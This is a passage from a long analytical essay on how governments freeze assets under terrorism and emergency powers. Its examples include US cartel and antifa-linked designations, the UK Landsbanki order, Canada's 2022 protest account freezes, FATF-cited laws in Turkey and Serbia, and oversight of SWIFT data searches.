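Investigators need to be able to freeze an account before they finish their work, because a guilty owner could empty it in an afternoon. That risk justifies a freeze of days or weeks, until someone independent can look at the evidence, but not one that lasts as long as the investigators like.

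### Drug cartels

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed Executive Order 14157, which opened both terrorist labels to drug cartels. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Designating Cartels and Other Organizations as Foreign Terrorist Organizations* (2025), declared a new emergency under IEEPA and gave the Secretary of State 14 days to recommend which groups should get the FTO label, the SDGT label or both.

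On February 20, 2025, the State Department listed six Mexican cartels and two gangs, Tren de Aragua and MS-13, as foreign terrorist organisations (FTOs). It had named only 18 FTOs in the previous decade, and none between December 2021 and Trump's return, according to Task & Purpose, a military news site. By early September 2025 it had added 14, twelve of them criminal organisations. The Washington Times (2025) put the total at 25 by the end of December. WFTV's *Trump list of US-designated 'foreign terrorist organizations' in Latin America*, an Associated Press story from September 2026, lists 21 criminal groups from Latin America and the Caribbean alone.

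On November 13, 2026, the addition of Los Lorenzanas, a Guatemalan trafficking family, brought the total to at least 22. That day's notice from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), *Counter Narcotics and Counter Terrorism Designations* (2026), also added the terrorist label SDGT to the entry for another Guatemalan organisation, Los Huistas, while keeping its existing label. OFAC had already blocked the group's property under an order on drug trafficking, so it did not need the terrorist label to freeze the group's money.

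The labels add pressure on third parties. The SDGT label brings the threat against foreign banks. The FTO label makes it a crime to knowingly give the group "material support", which covers money, goods and services and carries up to 20 years in prison. By the summer of 2026, the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) had counted at least 56 announced criminal cases alleging material support, and over 380 Latin American people and entities added to OFAC's list since January 2025.

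Some of those who deal with the groups have little choice. The Associated Press reports that gangs in the Mexican state of Michoacán extort money from every part of the economy, including the avocado trade. A packing company that pays a gang not to burn its trucks is giving money to a terrorist organisation, and may be committing a crime under American law if it does business in the United States. In Haiti, the listed coalition Viv Ansanm controls at least 85% of the capital, and aid groups have to negotiate with it to deliver food and water.

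The administration argues that the cartels are more than criminals. According to the order, they work with foreign terrorist groups and hostile governments, fight like insurgents, infiltrate governments across the hemisphere, and act as "quasi-governmental entities" in parts of Mexico. Some of this is well founded. The Jalisco New Generation Cartel has dropped explosives from drones and tried to assassinate Mexico City's police chief, and Viv Ansanm's attacks helped force out Haiti's prime minister.

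The usual objection to designating cartels as terrorist groups is that cartels want money. Nieberg and Schogol (2025), in *The U.S. Designated More Terrorist Groups in 2025*, quote José Enrique Arrioja, a specialist at the Americas Society/Council of the Americas, as saying that cartels "want to coexist with whatever the political regime is in power". On this view, terrorists use violence to change politics, while traffickers use it to keep the police away. The two need different responses, because a group that lives on profit will treat a freeze as a business expense and adapt, and if it fails, someone else will take over its customers.

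American law is less clear about motive than either camp suggests. A group can qualify as a foreign terrorist organization under either of two definitions, and only one requires "politically motivated violence". The other lists violent acts such as hijacking and assassination. It excludes the use of guns and explosives "for mere personal monetary gain", so Congress did distinguish terrorists from robbers. But the exclusion applies only to that item, and a cartel that assassinates officials can still qualify under another. Bush's order falls between the two definitions because it requires no ideology, only an apparent intent to intimidate civilians or coerce a government. A cartel that kills mayors plausibly has that intent.

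The terrorist label is therefore defensible for the most violent cartels, but harder to defend as a general policy towards traffickers. The Washington Times summarises the President's argument as one about results, since fentanyl kills tens of thousands of Americans a year, far more than radical Islamic terrorism does. Those deaths are a good reason to go after fentanyl, but using them as the test for terrorism would classify anyone whose product kills enough people as a terrorist.

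The American government has also used the label well beyond finance. The Associated Press describes the strategy as a pretext for the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, and for dozens of attacks on alleged drug boats that killed more than 200 people. Neither the 1996 law nor IEEPA authorises military force. Less than six weeks before the capture, the State Department had listed the Cartel de los Soles, which the government alleged Maduro led. According to the same story, it is "not a cartel per se", because the name began as a loose term for officers who had grown rich from drugs.

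### Antifa-linked groups and the domestic question

American law has no list of domestic terrorist organisations, and only foreign groups can be designated as FTOs. So the order Trump signed on September 22, 2025, calling antifa a domestic terrorist organisation, froze no assets. That order, the White House's *Designating Antifa as a Domestic Terrorist Organization* (2025), describes antifa as a "militarist, anarchist enterprise". The Congressional Research Service had found in 2020 that the American movement was decentralised and had no unifying structure, which makes it hard to identify members or bank accounts. Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), directing federal agencies to investigate networks behind political violence. The Brennan Center for Justice (2025), a civil liberties institute, called both documents "ungrounded in fact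 and law".

The administration then turned to groups abroad. On November 13, 2025, State gave the SDGT label to four European groups that it linked to antifa, and it added the FTO label a week later. The groups were Antifa Ost in Germany, the Informal Anarchist Federation in Italy, and Armed Proletarian Justice and Revolutionary Class Self-Defense in Greece. Just Security's *State Dept’s Foreign Terrorist Designations Undermine Claims of “Antifa” Threat* argues that they did not meet the legal test, because State had not shown that any of them threatened Americans. Only Antifa Ost openly used the antifa name. One of the Greek groups had claimed two attacks, which caused little damage and no injuries. State attributed no attack to Antifa Ost after February 2023, and the German interior ministry considered the group much less capable of violence than before.

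On the public evidence, Just Security is probably right about the threat to Americans, but that would matter less in court than one might expect, because the test also covers threats to American foreign policy and economic interests. In 1999 the federal appeals court in Washington also held that judges may not second-guess the Secretary of State's finding that a group poses such a threat. Courts can check whether a group is foreign and engages in terrorism, but the Secretary alone decides whether it meets the requirement that ties the power to American security.

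The choice of targets also raised suspicion. Antifa Ost's attacks in Budapest took place around an annual neo-Nazi rally. Germany, Canada and other countries have banned some of the far-right groups that attend, and the administration had not designated any of those groups. State gave the SDGT label to a Russian white supremacist group in 2020, so the category can cover the far right. But officials have used it more readily against one side, and nothing in the order prevents that.

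In August 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned Palestine Action, Autistici Inventati and Masar Badil over alleged terrorism ties. Palestine Action is a British group that has broken into defence companies and military bases, and Britain banned it as a terrorist organisation in July 2025. Treasury accuses it of supporting acts that injured police officers and did millions of dollars of damage to military equipment. Its co-founder, Huda Ammori, responded that Trump was "taking inspiration from Britain's repression", according to JURIST's *US Treasury sanctions Palestine Action, two other groups over alleged terrorism ties* (2026). The UK Supreme Court was due to hear her challenge to the British ban on November 4 and 5.

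Treasury based both designations on support for "an act of terrorism". This criterion requires no threat to Americans, so it avoids the difficulty that critics had raised about the European groups. Damaging aircraft to change British policy fits the order's definition fairly easily. The emergency that Bush declared over the September 11 attacks now also covers Autistici Inventati, an email provider in Tuscany. The case against it is weaker, because Treasury's announcement describes hosting, encrypted email and chat for vetted users, among them the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), a listed armed group, but does not identify an attack that these services supported.

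Every group in these two rounds is based abroad, but the effects reach Americans. Treasury's ban covers receiving services from a listed group as well as paying it. JURIST notes that OFAC gave people until September 25 to wind down their dealings with Autistici Inventati. An American activist with an account there had to leave by then, unless one of IEEPA's exemptions applied. Treasury can also designate Americans who support a listed foreign group, and prosecutors can charge them with material support. In 2010 the US Supreme Court upheld the material-support law even as applied to Americans who wanted to teach the PKK how to settle disputes peacefully.

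An article in Lawfare, a national security publication, argues that the administration lists marginal foreign groups to "manufacture a foreign nexus" and so use counterterrorism powers that it could never use on domestic politics alone. *Trump Administration Linking Its Domestic Enemies to Foreign Terrorists* (Patel, 2026) similarly warns of false claims of foreign ties. Motive is hard to prove, but officials have been fairly open about the direction of the policy. The 2026 national counterterrorism strategy names violent left-wing extremists as one of three major threats, alongside Islamist groups and "Narcoterrorists", according to Common Dreams, a left-wing news site. In July 2026, in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now!, Secretary of State Marco Rubio presented the four European designations as part of NSPM-7 work and promised "more designations soon".

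Treasury says in OFAC's published guidance that the United States does not sanction people for political speech or other constitutionally protected activity. This is a statement of policy. A court could enforce the constitutional protections behind it, but a sanctioned person would first have to sue, with their money already frozen.

### What the courts changed

American charities have brought the most important cases on frozen assets in the United States. In February 2006 OFAC froze about $1 million belonging to KindHearts, a Muslim charity in Toledo, Ohio, while it investigated possible links to Hamas, and told the charity little about the case against it. In August 2009 a federal judge in Ohio, James Carr, ruled that the freeze was a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, so the government needed probable cause and a judge's approval. He also found that OFAC had denied the charity proper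 notice and a meaningful chance to respond. In a later ruling on remedies, he let the government seek a finding of probable cause after the fact instead of returning the money. The two sides settled, and KindHearts closed without OFAC ever designating it.

The Al Haramain Islamic Foundation of Oregon, an arm of a Saudi charity, was less successful. OFAC froze its assets in February 2004 and designated it that September. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that OFAC had told the charity only one of its three reasons. The court said OFAC should also have offered an unclassified summary of the secret evidence, or let a lawyer with security clearance see it. It held that OFAC needed a warrant to freeze the assets of an organisation inside the United States. But it also decided that the charity would have lost even with proper notice, and upheld the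 designation.

The Ninth Circuit limited the designation's effects in one respect, holding that the First Amendment protected a community group in Oregon that wanted to hold joint events and press conferences with Al Haramain. Neither ruling questioned the definition of terrorism, and neither binds the whole country. A judge in Washington, D.C., had held in 2002 that such a freeze is not a seizure. Congress has kept IEEPA's power to freeze assets during an investigation, without adding a warrant requirement or a deadline.

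Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, had more success in Europe, though it took him more than a decade. The UN committee put him on the al-Qaida list in October 2001, and the European Union copied the listing into its own law within days. Nobody showed him the evidence. In September 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him, holding that the EU had to respect fundamental rights even when carrying out a Security Council decision. The court kept the freeze in force for three months so that officials could fix the procedure. They sent him a summary of reasons, considered his reply and renewed the freeze that November.

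Kadi also won his second lawsuit. In July 2013 the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether at least one of the stated reasons has a solid factual basis, and found that none of the reasons against Kadi did. The UN had already removed him from its list in October 2012. A US judge, applying a more deferential standard, had upheld the separate US freeze in March 2012, and OFAC did not lift it until 2014.

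His first victory helped change the UN's procedure. In December 2009 the Security Council created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who reviews requests for removal from the list. Since 2011, the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless the whole committee votes to keep it or a member refers the case to the Council. Dozens of people have come off the list this way. The office covers only the ISIL and al-Qaida list, so it cannot help people whose own governments have frozen their assets under resolution 1373.

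Britain's courts came closest to narrowing the category itself. The government had carried out both UN resolutions through orders that Parliament never debated, relying on a short 1946 statute. One order let the Treasury freeze the assets of anyone it had reasonable grounds to suspect of involvement in terrorism. The UK Supreme Court struck it down in *Ahmed v HM Treasury* in January 2010. Resolution 1373 covers people who commit or attempt terrorist acts, and the judges held that ministers could not extend this to suspects without clear authority from Parliament. Lord Hope described the people on the lists as effectively prisoners of the state, because they needed permission for everyday spending. One of them was on the UN list even though the British government was asking the UN to remove him.

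The court refused to delay the effect of its ruling. Within two weeks, Parliament passed an emergency Act that made the quashed order valid retrospectively. A fuller Act that December required reasonable belief, a higher standard than suspicion, for any freeze lasting longer than 30 days. Each designation expired after a year unless the Treasury renewed it, and the designated person could appeal to a court.

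Those safeguards lasted about a decade. Parliament passed the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 to replace EU sanctions law after Brexit. The Act dropped the yearly expiry and brought back the test of reasonable grounds to suspect, which the Supreme Court had rejected in 2010, when Parliament had not approved it. In January 2025 the government used that test to freeze the assets of Blood and Honour, a neo-Nazi network.

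## Freezing powers used on a failing bank, protesters and charities

Parliament debated the freezing power in Part 2 of the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001*, but never debated the British orders that the Supreme Court struck down in *Ahmed v HM Treasury*. Several peers warned that the wording of the 2001 power reached well beyond terrorism. In 2008 the Treasury used it on an Icelandic bank that nobody suspected of terrorism.

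### What ministers told Parliament in 2001

The government introduced the bill two months after the September 11 attacks. On November 27, 2001, Lord Rooker, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords that Parts 1 and 2 were "specific to terrorism". A few sentences later, he described Part 2 as a power to freeze assets "wherever there is an overseas threat to the UK economy" (Hansard, *HL Deb 27 November 2001 vol 629 cc142-62*).

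Section 4 matched his remark about the economy. It lets the Treasury freeze funds if it has reason to believe that someone has harmed the British economy, or part of it, or will probably do so. The Treasury can also act on a threat to the life or property of British nationals or residents. In either case, the person responsible must be a foreign government or live abroad. The section doesn't mention terrorism, and the harmful action need not be illegal.

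The next day Lord Goodhart, a Liberal Democrat lawyer, proposed adding the words "involving terrorism". He gave the example of a Japanese carmaker choosing between Britain and Switzerland for a new factory. If the Swiss government offered the carmaker a tax holiday, he said, that would harm the British economy, so in theory the Treasury could stop everyone in Britain from paying money to the Swiss government. Lord McIntosh, who answered for the government, did not dispute this reading, according to Hansard's *HL Deb 28 November 2001 vol 629 cc329-69* (2001).

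Goodhart also said the power was so wide because its drafters had taken the phrase about economic detriment from a 1964 Act. He thought the phrase had a narrower purpose there, which was to let Britain block payments that a foreign government had ordered someone to make. The official explanatory notes on *Part 2*, however, describe the 1964 power as already covering the assets of foreign governments and residents who harmed the economy, and McIntosh said that Britain had used it against Iraq and Serbia. On the government's account, then, Part 2 mostly modernised an old economic sanction, which was a respectable aim but had little to do with September 11.

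McIntosh refused the amendment mainly because officials acting quickly could not always prove that terrorism was involved. This is a good argument for a low standard of proof, which the bill already had, since the Treasury needed only a reasonable belief. Parliament could have required a reasonable belief that terrorism was involved. McIntosh was more candid in his other reason, that the power should also cover wars and civil unrest.

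McIntosh assured peers that freezing orders were "for use only in emergencies and in defence of national security". Viscount Goschen then asked whether the clause could refer to national security, and McIntosh replied that the existing wording was more helpful. He also rejected a proposal to limit the economic ground to conduct that was unlawful or intended to do harm, and another that would have made the Treasury revoke an order once the grounds for it no longer applied. He pointed instead to European law, human rights law and world trade rules, which he expected to restrain the Treasury.

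Lord Elton objected that emergency legislation should deal only with the emergency that prompted it. Lord Renton answered that not all emergencies involve terrorism. Lord Goodhart was still unsatisfied but withdrew his amendment, and the clause passed as drafted.

Parliament did get some procedural limits on the power. An order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and in any case after two years. The Treasury can replace an expired order, but the new one also needs Parliament's approval.

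### Landsbanki

Landsbanki, one of Iceland's three big banks, took deposits from about 300,000 British savers through an online branch called Icesave. It failed, and the Icelandic authorities took control of it on October 7, 2008. Iceland's government guaranteed deposits in the bank's Icelandic branches but not the deposits of savers abroad.

HM Treasury signed *The Landsbanki Freezing Order 2008* (2008) at 10:00 the next morning. It took effect at 10:10 and reached Parliament at noon. The order covered everything Landsbanki owned, held or controlled, along with any funds relating to the bank held by Iceland's government, central bank or financial regulator, or by the bank's receivers. Anyone who dealt with the money without a licence risked up to two years in prison.

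Reports of the sum differ. *Iceland bank freeze ‘used anti-terror laws’*, a British political news story, gave an estimated £4 billion. JURIST's *UK Treasury invokes anti-terrorism law to protect investors in Iceland bank* (2008) gave nearly $4 billion, a little over half as much at that week's exchange rate.

HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Landsbanki Freezing Order 2008* (2008) gives the order's objective as "To avoid detriment to the UK economy" and does not claim that terrorism was involved. In it, the Treasury accuses Iceland of using Landsbanki's assets to protect only Icelandic savers, which it calls discriminatory and unlawful under the rules of the European Economic Area (EEA), the single market that Iceland shares with the EU. A House of Lords committee that checks new orders noted in a footnote to its *Twenty-Ninth Report* (2008) that Part 2 "contains no explicit reference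 to terrorism".

The Treasury chose this Act because its new banking law did not cover Icesave. That same week it used the banking law to move deposits out of two other Icelandic-owned banks, Heritable and Kaupthing Singer & Friedlander. But that law applied only to banks incorporated in Britain, and Icesave was a branch of an Icelandic company. If Goodhart's two words had gone into the Act, the Treasury would have needed a new statute, and the bank's remaining British assets could have left the country in the meantime.

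The order fits the text fairly well. British savers stood to lose billions, which would harm at least part of the economy, and the people responsible were abroad. The Treasury's legal complaint about Iceland has looked weaker since January 2013, when the EFTA Court, which rules on EEA law for Iceland, dismissed a case accusing the country of breaking the deposit-guarantee rules, including the discrimination claim as the regulator had framed it. The ruling doesn't make the freeze unlawful, because the test in section 4 is what the Treasury reasonably believed on the day.

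The name of the Act offended Icelanders most. The Treasury's website listed Landsbanki among its sanctions targets, alongside al-Qaida and the Taliban. A protest petition gathered more than 80,000 signatures in a country of about 320,000 people. Iceland's ambassador sent nearly 1,400 letters to members of both Houses of Parliament, according to the Government of Iceland (2009). He stressed the House of Commons Treasury Committee's view that the freeze had made Britain "an active participant rather than a passive observer" in Iceland's crisis.

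Many in Iceland also blamed Britain for the fall of Kaupthing, the country's largest bank, a day after the order. In a 2012 note, which ministers described in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 25th June 2012* (2012), the Treasury concluded that the freezing powers had no "direct impact" on Kaupthing's failure. But the Treasury was reviewing its own decision, and the lack of a "direct" impact does not rule out damage to confidence, which a struggling bank needs most.

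Both Houses approved the order. Iceland took advice from the law firm Lovells on overturning it (Government of Iceland, 2009), but no British court ruled on whether it was lawful. In November 2008, seven weeks after the freeze, Parliament created a specific procedure for challenging such orders. The Treasury lifted the freeze in June 2009, well before the two-year limit, and Landsbanki (2009) welcomed this as a step towards getting the best price for its assets. During the freeze, the Bank of England offered Landsbanki a secured loan of up to £100 million to help repay British creditors, even though it was on a sanctions list.

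Officials acted within the text of the Act, although people often cite this case as the abuse of an anti-terrorism power. Parliament had passed an economic sanctions power inside an anti-terrorism Act, after a minister had told it that the power was specific to terrorism. Anyone who wanted to know the power's limits in 2001 had to read section 4 rather than rely on the Act's title.

### Canada's emergency order

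Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 has much stricter wording. It replaced the War Measures Act, which the government had used in 1970 to arrest hundreds of people after separatists in Quebec kidnapped two officials. To declare a "public order emergency", the cabinet needs reasonable grounds to believe that there is a threat to the security of Canada. The definition of such threats comes from the law governing the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), and the relevant part covers serious violence against people or property for a political, religious or ideological end. The situation must also be a national emergency that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively.

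In late January 2022, truckers and others opposed to Covid-19 rules drove to Ottawa and occupied the streets around Parliament. Related blockades closed border crossings, including the bridge between Windsor and Detroit that carries a large share of Canada's trade with the United States. On February 14 the government declared a public order emergency under the Emergencies Act, which had never been used before.

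The Emergency Economic Measures Order took effect the next day. It required banks, credit unions, insurers, crowdfunding platforms and others to stop dealing with the property of any "designated person". The term covered anyone engaged "directly or indirectly" in the assemblies that the government had just banned, and no official had to designate them. The ban also applied to people who gave money to support the assemblies.

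Financial institutions had to keep checking whether any of their customers fitted this description. When they found one, they had to freeze the accounts and tell the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) or CSIS. The order protected them from lawsuits if they complied in good faith. It did not require a judge's approval, notice to the customer or any way to appeal.

In practice the banks relied heavily on names from the RCMP. They froze about 280 accounts holding roughly C$8 million. The RCMP said it had not given banks a list of donors, though the order's wording would have allowed it to. Banks began releasing accounts around February 21, after the police had cleared central Ottawa, and the government revoked the order on February 23, nine days after the episode began.

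A court had already shown that it could act quickly. On February 10, before the emergency was declared, Ontario's government got a court order blocking the distribution of donations made to the protest through the website GiveSendGo. That order dealt with a large pool of money and a known platform. Going to a judge over hundreds of personal accounts would have been slower, but the Ontario case makes it hard to argue that courts could not have helped.

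### The inquiry and the courts disagree

The Act requires a public inquiry after every emergency, with a report to Parliament within 360 days. Paul Rouleau, an Ontario appeal judge, led the inquiry into this emergency. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and several ministers testified under oath. In February 2023 Rouleau concluded that the cabinet had met the Act's threshold, but said he did not reach this conclusion easily and did not find the facts behind it overwhelming.

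Rouleau considered most of the emergency measures appropriate and effective. He criticized the freezes because the order left banks no discretion and gave people no clear way to regain access to their money after they stopped protesting. Under the order, a driver who obeyed the police and went home on the first day was in no better position than one who stayed.

In January 2024, Judge Richard Mosley of the Federal Court reached the opposite conclusion about the threshold in four lawsuits brought by civil liberties groups and others. He accepted that the blockades had done real economic harm, but economic harm is not the serious violence that the definition requires. Police had found a cache of weapons near the blockade at Coutts, Alberta, and had dealt with it under ordinary criminal law. He held that the declaration was unreasonable and went beyond the cabinet's powers.

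Mosley also ruled that the economic order breached section 8 of Canada's Charter of Rights, which protects against unreasonable searches and seizures. The police could pass a name to a bank on a bare belief that the person was involved, without meeting any objective standard. Freezes on joint accounts could leave a spouse who had nothing to do with the protest unable to buy groceries.

On January 16, 2026, the Federal Court of Appeal dismissed every appeal before it (Mach, *FCA upholds 2024 ruling that Liberal government unreasonably invoked Emergencies Act*, 2026). The decision was unanimous (Lawfare). The judges agreed that the account freezes and the information-sharing both breached section 8 and that the government had not justified the breach (JURIST, *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable*, 2026). Making banks give protesters' financial details to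 the RCMP and CSIS was an unreasonable search (National Magazine, *Federal Court of Appeal says use of Emergencies Act was overreach*).

The government said that day that it was reviewing the ruling. Bronskill (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the government would ask the Supreme Court of Canada to hear a further appeal.

Rouleau and the judges considered much the same events but disagreed, mostly about how strictly to read the Act. Rouleau gave weight to the cabinet's fear that a volatile situation would turn violent. Mosley admitted that he might have made the same decision in the cabinet's place, but he ruled with hindsight and fuller legal argument. Another government in the same position might well make the same decision, though it would now have to explain why the 2026 ruling did not apply.

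The Act's deadlines did some good. A declaration lapses after 30 days unless Parliament extends it, and Parliament must vote on it almost immediately. The House of Commons confirmed this declaration on February 21 by 185 votes to 151, and the government revoked it two days later, while the Senate was still debating. By contrast, Landsbanki's assets stayed frozen for eight months, and some of the American freezes on charities lasted for years. The inquiry made the cabinet's reasons public within a year, even though the government had won its vote and might have preferred to drop the matter.

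Neither safeguard could help people during the nine days they had no access to their money. Mosley's ruling came 23 months after the freeze ended, and the appeal ruling almost four years after. The Act provides for reasonable compensation for losses, which can cover a missed mortgage payment. But revoking the order did not take back the information that banks had given to the police and the intelligence service, or erase a bank's own record that it had flagged a customer.

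### Turkey and Serbia cite an international standard

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It evaluates how well countries follow its recommendations, which are not a treaty, and puts those that fall short on a public "grey list". Foreign banks tend to treat customers from a grey-listed country as riskier, so governments work hard to stay off the list.

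The FATF adopted the original version of Recommendation 8, on non-profit organisations, in October 2001. It considered charities particularly vulnerable to terrorists and told countries to review whether their laws were adequate. Like the Security Council's resolution 1373, the recommendation left each government to decide who counted as a terrorist. A government that wanted more control over its critics could therefore claim that the international community had asked for the new powers.

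Turkey did this with Law 7262, which its parliament passed on December 27, 2020, less than two weeks after receiving the bill. An FATF evaluation a year earlier had found gaps in Turkey's rules. The law's title refers to preventing the financing of weapons of mass destruction, but only a few of its 43 articles deal with that. Others changed the general laws on associations and fundraising.

Under those changes, the interior minister could suspend an association's staff or board members once prosecutors had charged them with terrorist financing, drug trafficking or money laundering. The minister could also ask a court to halt the association's activities. Government inspectors gained the power to audit associations every year and demand records from banks. Fines for raising money online without a permit rose to as much as 200,000 lira, then about $27,000.

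These rules applied to every association, from human rights groups to sports clubs, whatever its risk of financing terrorism. Turkish prosecutors had brought terrorism cases against many journalists, lawyers and activists since the failed coup of 2016, so a law that acts on a charge alone gave the government a good deal of power over its critics. Turkey does face serious terrorist violence, and the FATF had criticised real weaknesses, but the FATF had not asked for powers over the whole non-profit sector. It still added Turkey to its grey list in October 2021, and urged it to make sure that supervision did not disrupt legitimate non-profits. The FATF removed Turkey from the list in June 2024.

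In July 2020 journalists revealed that the anti-money-laundering agency in Serbia's finance ministry had asked banks for the account records of 20 individuals and 37 organisations. The list included investigative news outlets, human rights groups and other critics of the government. Serbian law already let the agency demand such records when it had grounds to suspect money laundering or terrorist financing.

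Officials called the requests routine. The agency never publicly explained what grounds it had to suspect so many of the country's best-known journalists and activists at once, and no terrorist-financing charge against any of them is publicly known. If the agency was assessing risks across the non-profit sector, as the FATF expects countries to do, it hardly needed reporters' personal accounts. Turkey had voted to widen its law, but Serbia's written limit stayed the same and the agency seems to have ignored it. No account was frozen in Serbia's case, but bank records can reveal a reporter's sources, and donors may hesitate to support a group whose accounts the state is reading.

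### How the FATF responded

In 2016, before either case, the FATF began to narrow Recommendation 8 by dropping the claim that non-profits are particularly vulnerable. FATF's *Non-profit organisations* calls this a "focused and limited revision". The softer wording was not enough to stop either government.

A larger revision followed in November 2023. FATF acknowledged in *Protecting non-profits from abuse for terrorist financing* (2023) that countries had misapplied and misinterpreted the recommendation and imposed disproportionate measures on non-profits. Its member governments went further at the meeting that approved the change, admitting "a chilling effect on legitimate and much-needed charitable and humanitarian activities" (quoted in Global NPO Coalition on FATF, *FATF Plenary approves revision of Recommendation 8 and Best Practices Paper*).

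Under the new text, countries should take targeted and proportionate measures "without unduly disrupting or impeding" legitimate groups, according to STGM, a Turkish civil society centre. The text applies only to organisations that fit the FATF's definition of a non-profit, which centres on raising or distributing money for good causes. RUSI's *FATF’s Recommendation 8*, from a British security think tank, gives the revision a mixed verdict. It welcomes the examples of practices that break the standard and the explicit exclusion of research and advocacy organisations, which should make it harder for governments to cite the FATF when they target a human rights group. But a government can still pass a law that targets such groups without citing the FATF.

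Enforcement is the harder problem. The FATF has long penalised countries for doing too little against terrorist financing, but until June 2025 it had no comparable procedure for those that did too much. The procedure it adopted then also covers the grey-listing process, where much of the documented suppression of non-profits has occurred, according to the Global NPO Coalition on FATF's *Key Outcomes from the June 2025 FATF Plenary Impacting Civil Society* (2025). MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe body that evaluates Serbia, describes its own version in *Mitigating the unintended consequences of the FATF Standards*.

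The people whose accounts are at stake cannot start the FATF's procedure. Global NPO Coalition on FATF's *UN Special Rapporteurs call for civil society's role in FATF mechanism* explains that starting it requires an FATF member and a second party, which can be another member, a member of one of the FATF's regional bodies, the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank. A Turkish charity would have to persuade a foreign government to complain about Turkey and then find a second party to join the complaint. People on the early UN terrorist lists similarly had to find a government willing to take up their case.

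## The terrorism-only limit on SWIFT payment data

Most purpose limits on financial powers depend on officials restraining themselves, or on courts that get involved months or years later. The Terrorist Finance Tracking Program (TFTP) also uses reviewers who don't work for the US government. They review each search that US Treasury analysts make of the international payment messages they hold, and can stop it if the target has too little to do with terrorism.

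The messages come from SWIFT, a bank-owned cooperative in Belgium that carries payment instructions between banks around the world but does not move the money itself. If a customer in Madrid pays a supplier in Karachi, the customer's bank sends a SWIFT message telling another bank whom to pay and how much. Analysts find names, addresses, account numbers, amounts, dates, bank branches and occasionally a bill of lading (a receipt for shipped goods) in the messages, according to Treasury's contribution to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022). From one suspect's account number, an analyst can trace who paid that person and where the money went next.

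### Secret subpoenas

Soon after September 11, 2001, Treasury began ordering SWIFT to hand over messages, using administrative subpoenas that needed no judge's approval. SWIFT kept identical copies of its messages on servers in Europe and the United States, so a subpoena for the American copy also reached payments between two European banks.

The *New York Times* revealed the programme to the public in June 2006. It reported that SWIFT's executives had considered withdrawing in 2003 because an emergency measure was becoming permanent. Senior American officials persuaded them to stay by agreeing to new controls, including SWIFT representatives who would work alongside the analysts and could block a search. The programme's most distinctive safeguard was therefore a concession to SWIFT, made years before any European government had a say.

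Belgium's privacy regulator concluded in September 2006 that SWIFT had broken Belgian data protection law. In 2007 the US Treasury promised the EU in writing that it would use the SWIFT data only against terrorism and would delete unused messages within five years. The EU had little means of enforcing the promise because the data was already in the United States.

### The European Parliament's veto

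SWIFT then reorganised its network and, from January 1, 2010, stored many European messages only in Europe. Treasury could not easily subpoena them there, so the United States needed the EU's agreement to keep receiving them.

EU governments signed an interim agreement on SWIFT data on November 30, 2009, one day before a new treaty gave the European Parliament a veto over such deals. Parliament vetoed the agreement on February 11, 2010, by 378 votes to 196. Members objected that SWIFT would hand over data in bulk, nearly all of it about people under no suspicion. They also objected that no judge or other independent authority would approve the requests, and that Europeans would have no good way to challenge misuse in American courts. Many also resented the timing of the signature.

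The objection to bulk transfers was the hardest to meet. SWIFT said it could not search the contents of its messages for a named person, so it could only send large batches for Treasury to search. Treasury also wanted old messages, because investigators often learn a suspect's name long after the relevant payments were made.

Parliament voted again five months later, on July 8, 2010, and approved a revised agreement that took effect on August 1. *Protecting Lives and Data*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the vote a test of whether Europe would remain a strong security partner. Under the revised agreement, Europol would check each request for data and could refuse it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, would appoint an overseer to monitor the searches alongside SWIFT's own.

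A promise that Europe would build its own tracking system mattered at least as much. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, reported that this plan was the key to the deal for Parliament. With its own system, Europe could search the data at home and send the United States only what concerned a particular terrorist trail, which would end the bulk transfers. The European Commission's *A European terrorist finance tracking system (EU TFTS)* (2013) examined whether this was feasible, but no such system followed. The agreement, which some members supported in 2010 because of that promise, has continued beyond its initial five-year term.

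### The request for data and Europol's check

Treasury asks for a new batch of messages about once a month. Each request names the types of message and geographic regions it covers. It must be as narrow as possible and explain why Treasury needs the messages to fight terrorism. It cannot cover the Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA), the system for ordinary euro transfers within Europe.

Even a narrow request collects data in bulk, because if it covers a certain type of transfer from a certain country, SWIFT sends the messages of everyone there who made one. Treasury keeps the volumes secret, arguing that terrorists could use them to work out which message types and regions to avoid. But it discloses that it extracts only 17% of all message types for the programme. After a review covering 2019 and 2020, it recommended dropping two types that had produced few useful leads.

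SWIFT can release the data only after Europol confirms that the request meets the agreement's conditions. In November 2010 Europol's Joint Supervisory Body, made up of national data protection authorities, inspected the first requests. Europol had approved all of them, even though the inspectors found them almost identical and too abstract for anyone to judge whether they were narrow enough. Treasury had supplied some of the missing detail orally, on condition that Europol's staff took no notes, so the inspectors could not check it.

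Treasury later told the Commission's reviewers that the early requests named only two suspects, both top al-Qaida leaders, which fits this finding. Treasury added more names and evidence after Europol asked for them, and by 2018–2021 a request averaged 136 pages. Europol's data protection officer advised on each one, and Europol typically answered within two days.

Europol has never found that a request failed the test. This is partly because Treasury learned what Europol wanted and wrote better requests, since the two sides exchange comments in advance. But Europol also has an interest in approving requests, because it receives almost half of all the leads from the searches. The European Commission stressed that Europol's work with the Americans on terrorist threats must stay separate from its work checking their requests. Someone with two days to check 136 pages could also easily miss a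 newly added country. In 2019 the EU's data protection supervisor inspected Europol's handling of the programme and found, among other things, that changes from one month's request to the next needed to be easier to see.

Europol's check has probably made Treasury document its requests better. It is weak evidence that the collection itself is narrow, because Europol has approved every request for more than a decade and so hasn't shown what kind of request it would reject.

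### Searches and the people who can stop them

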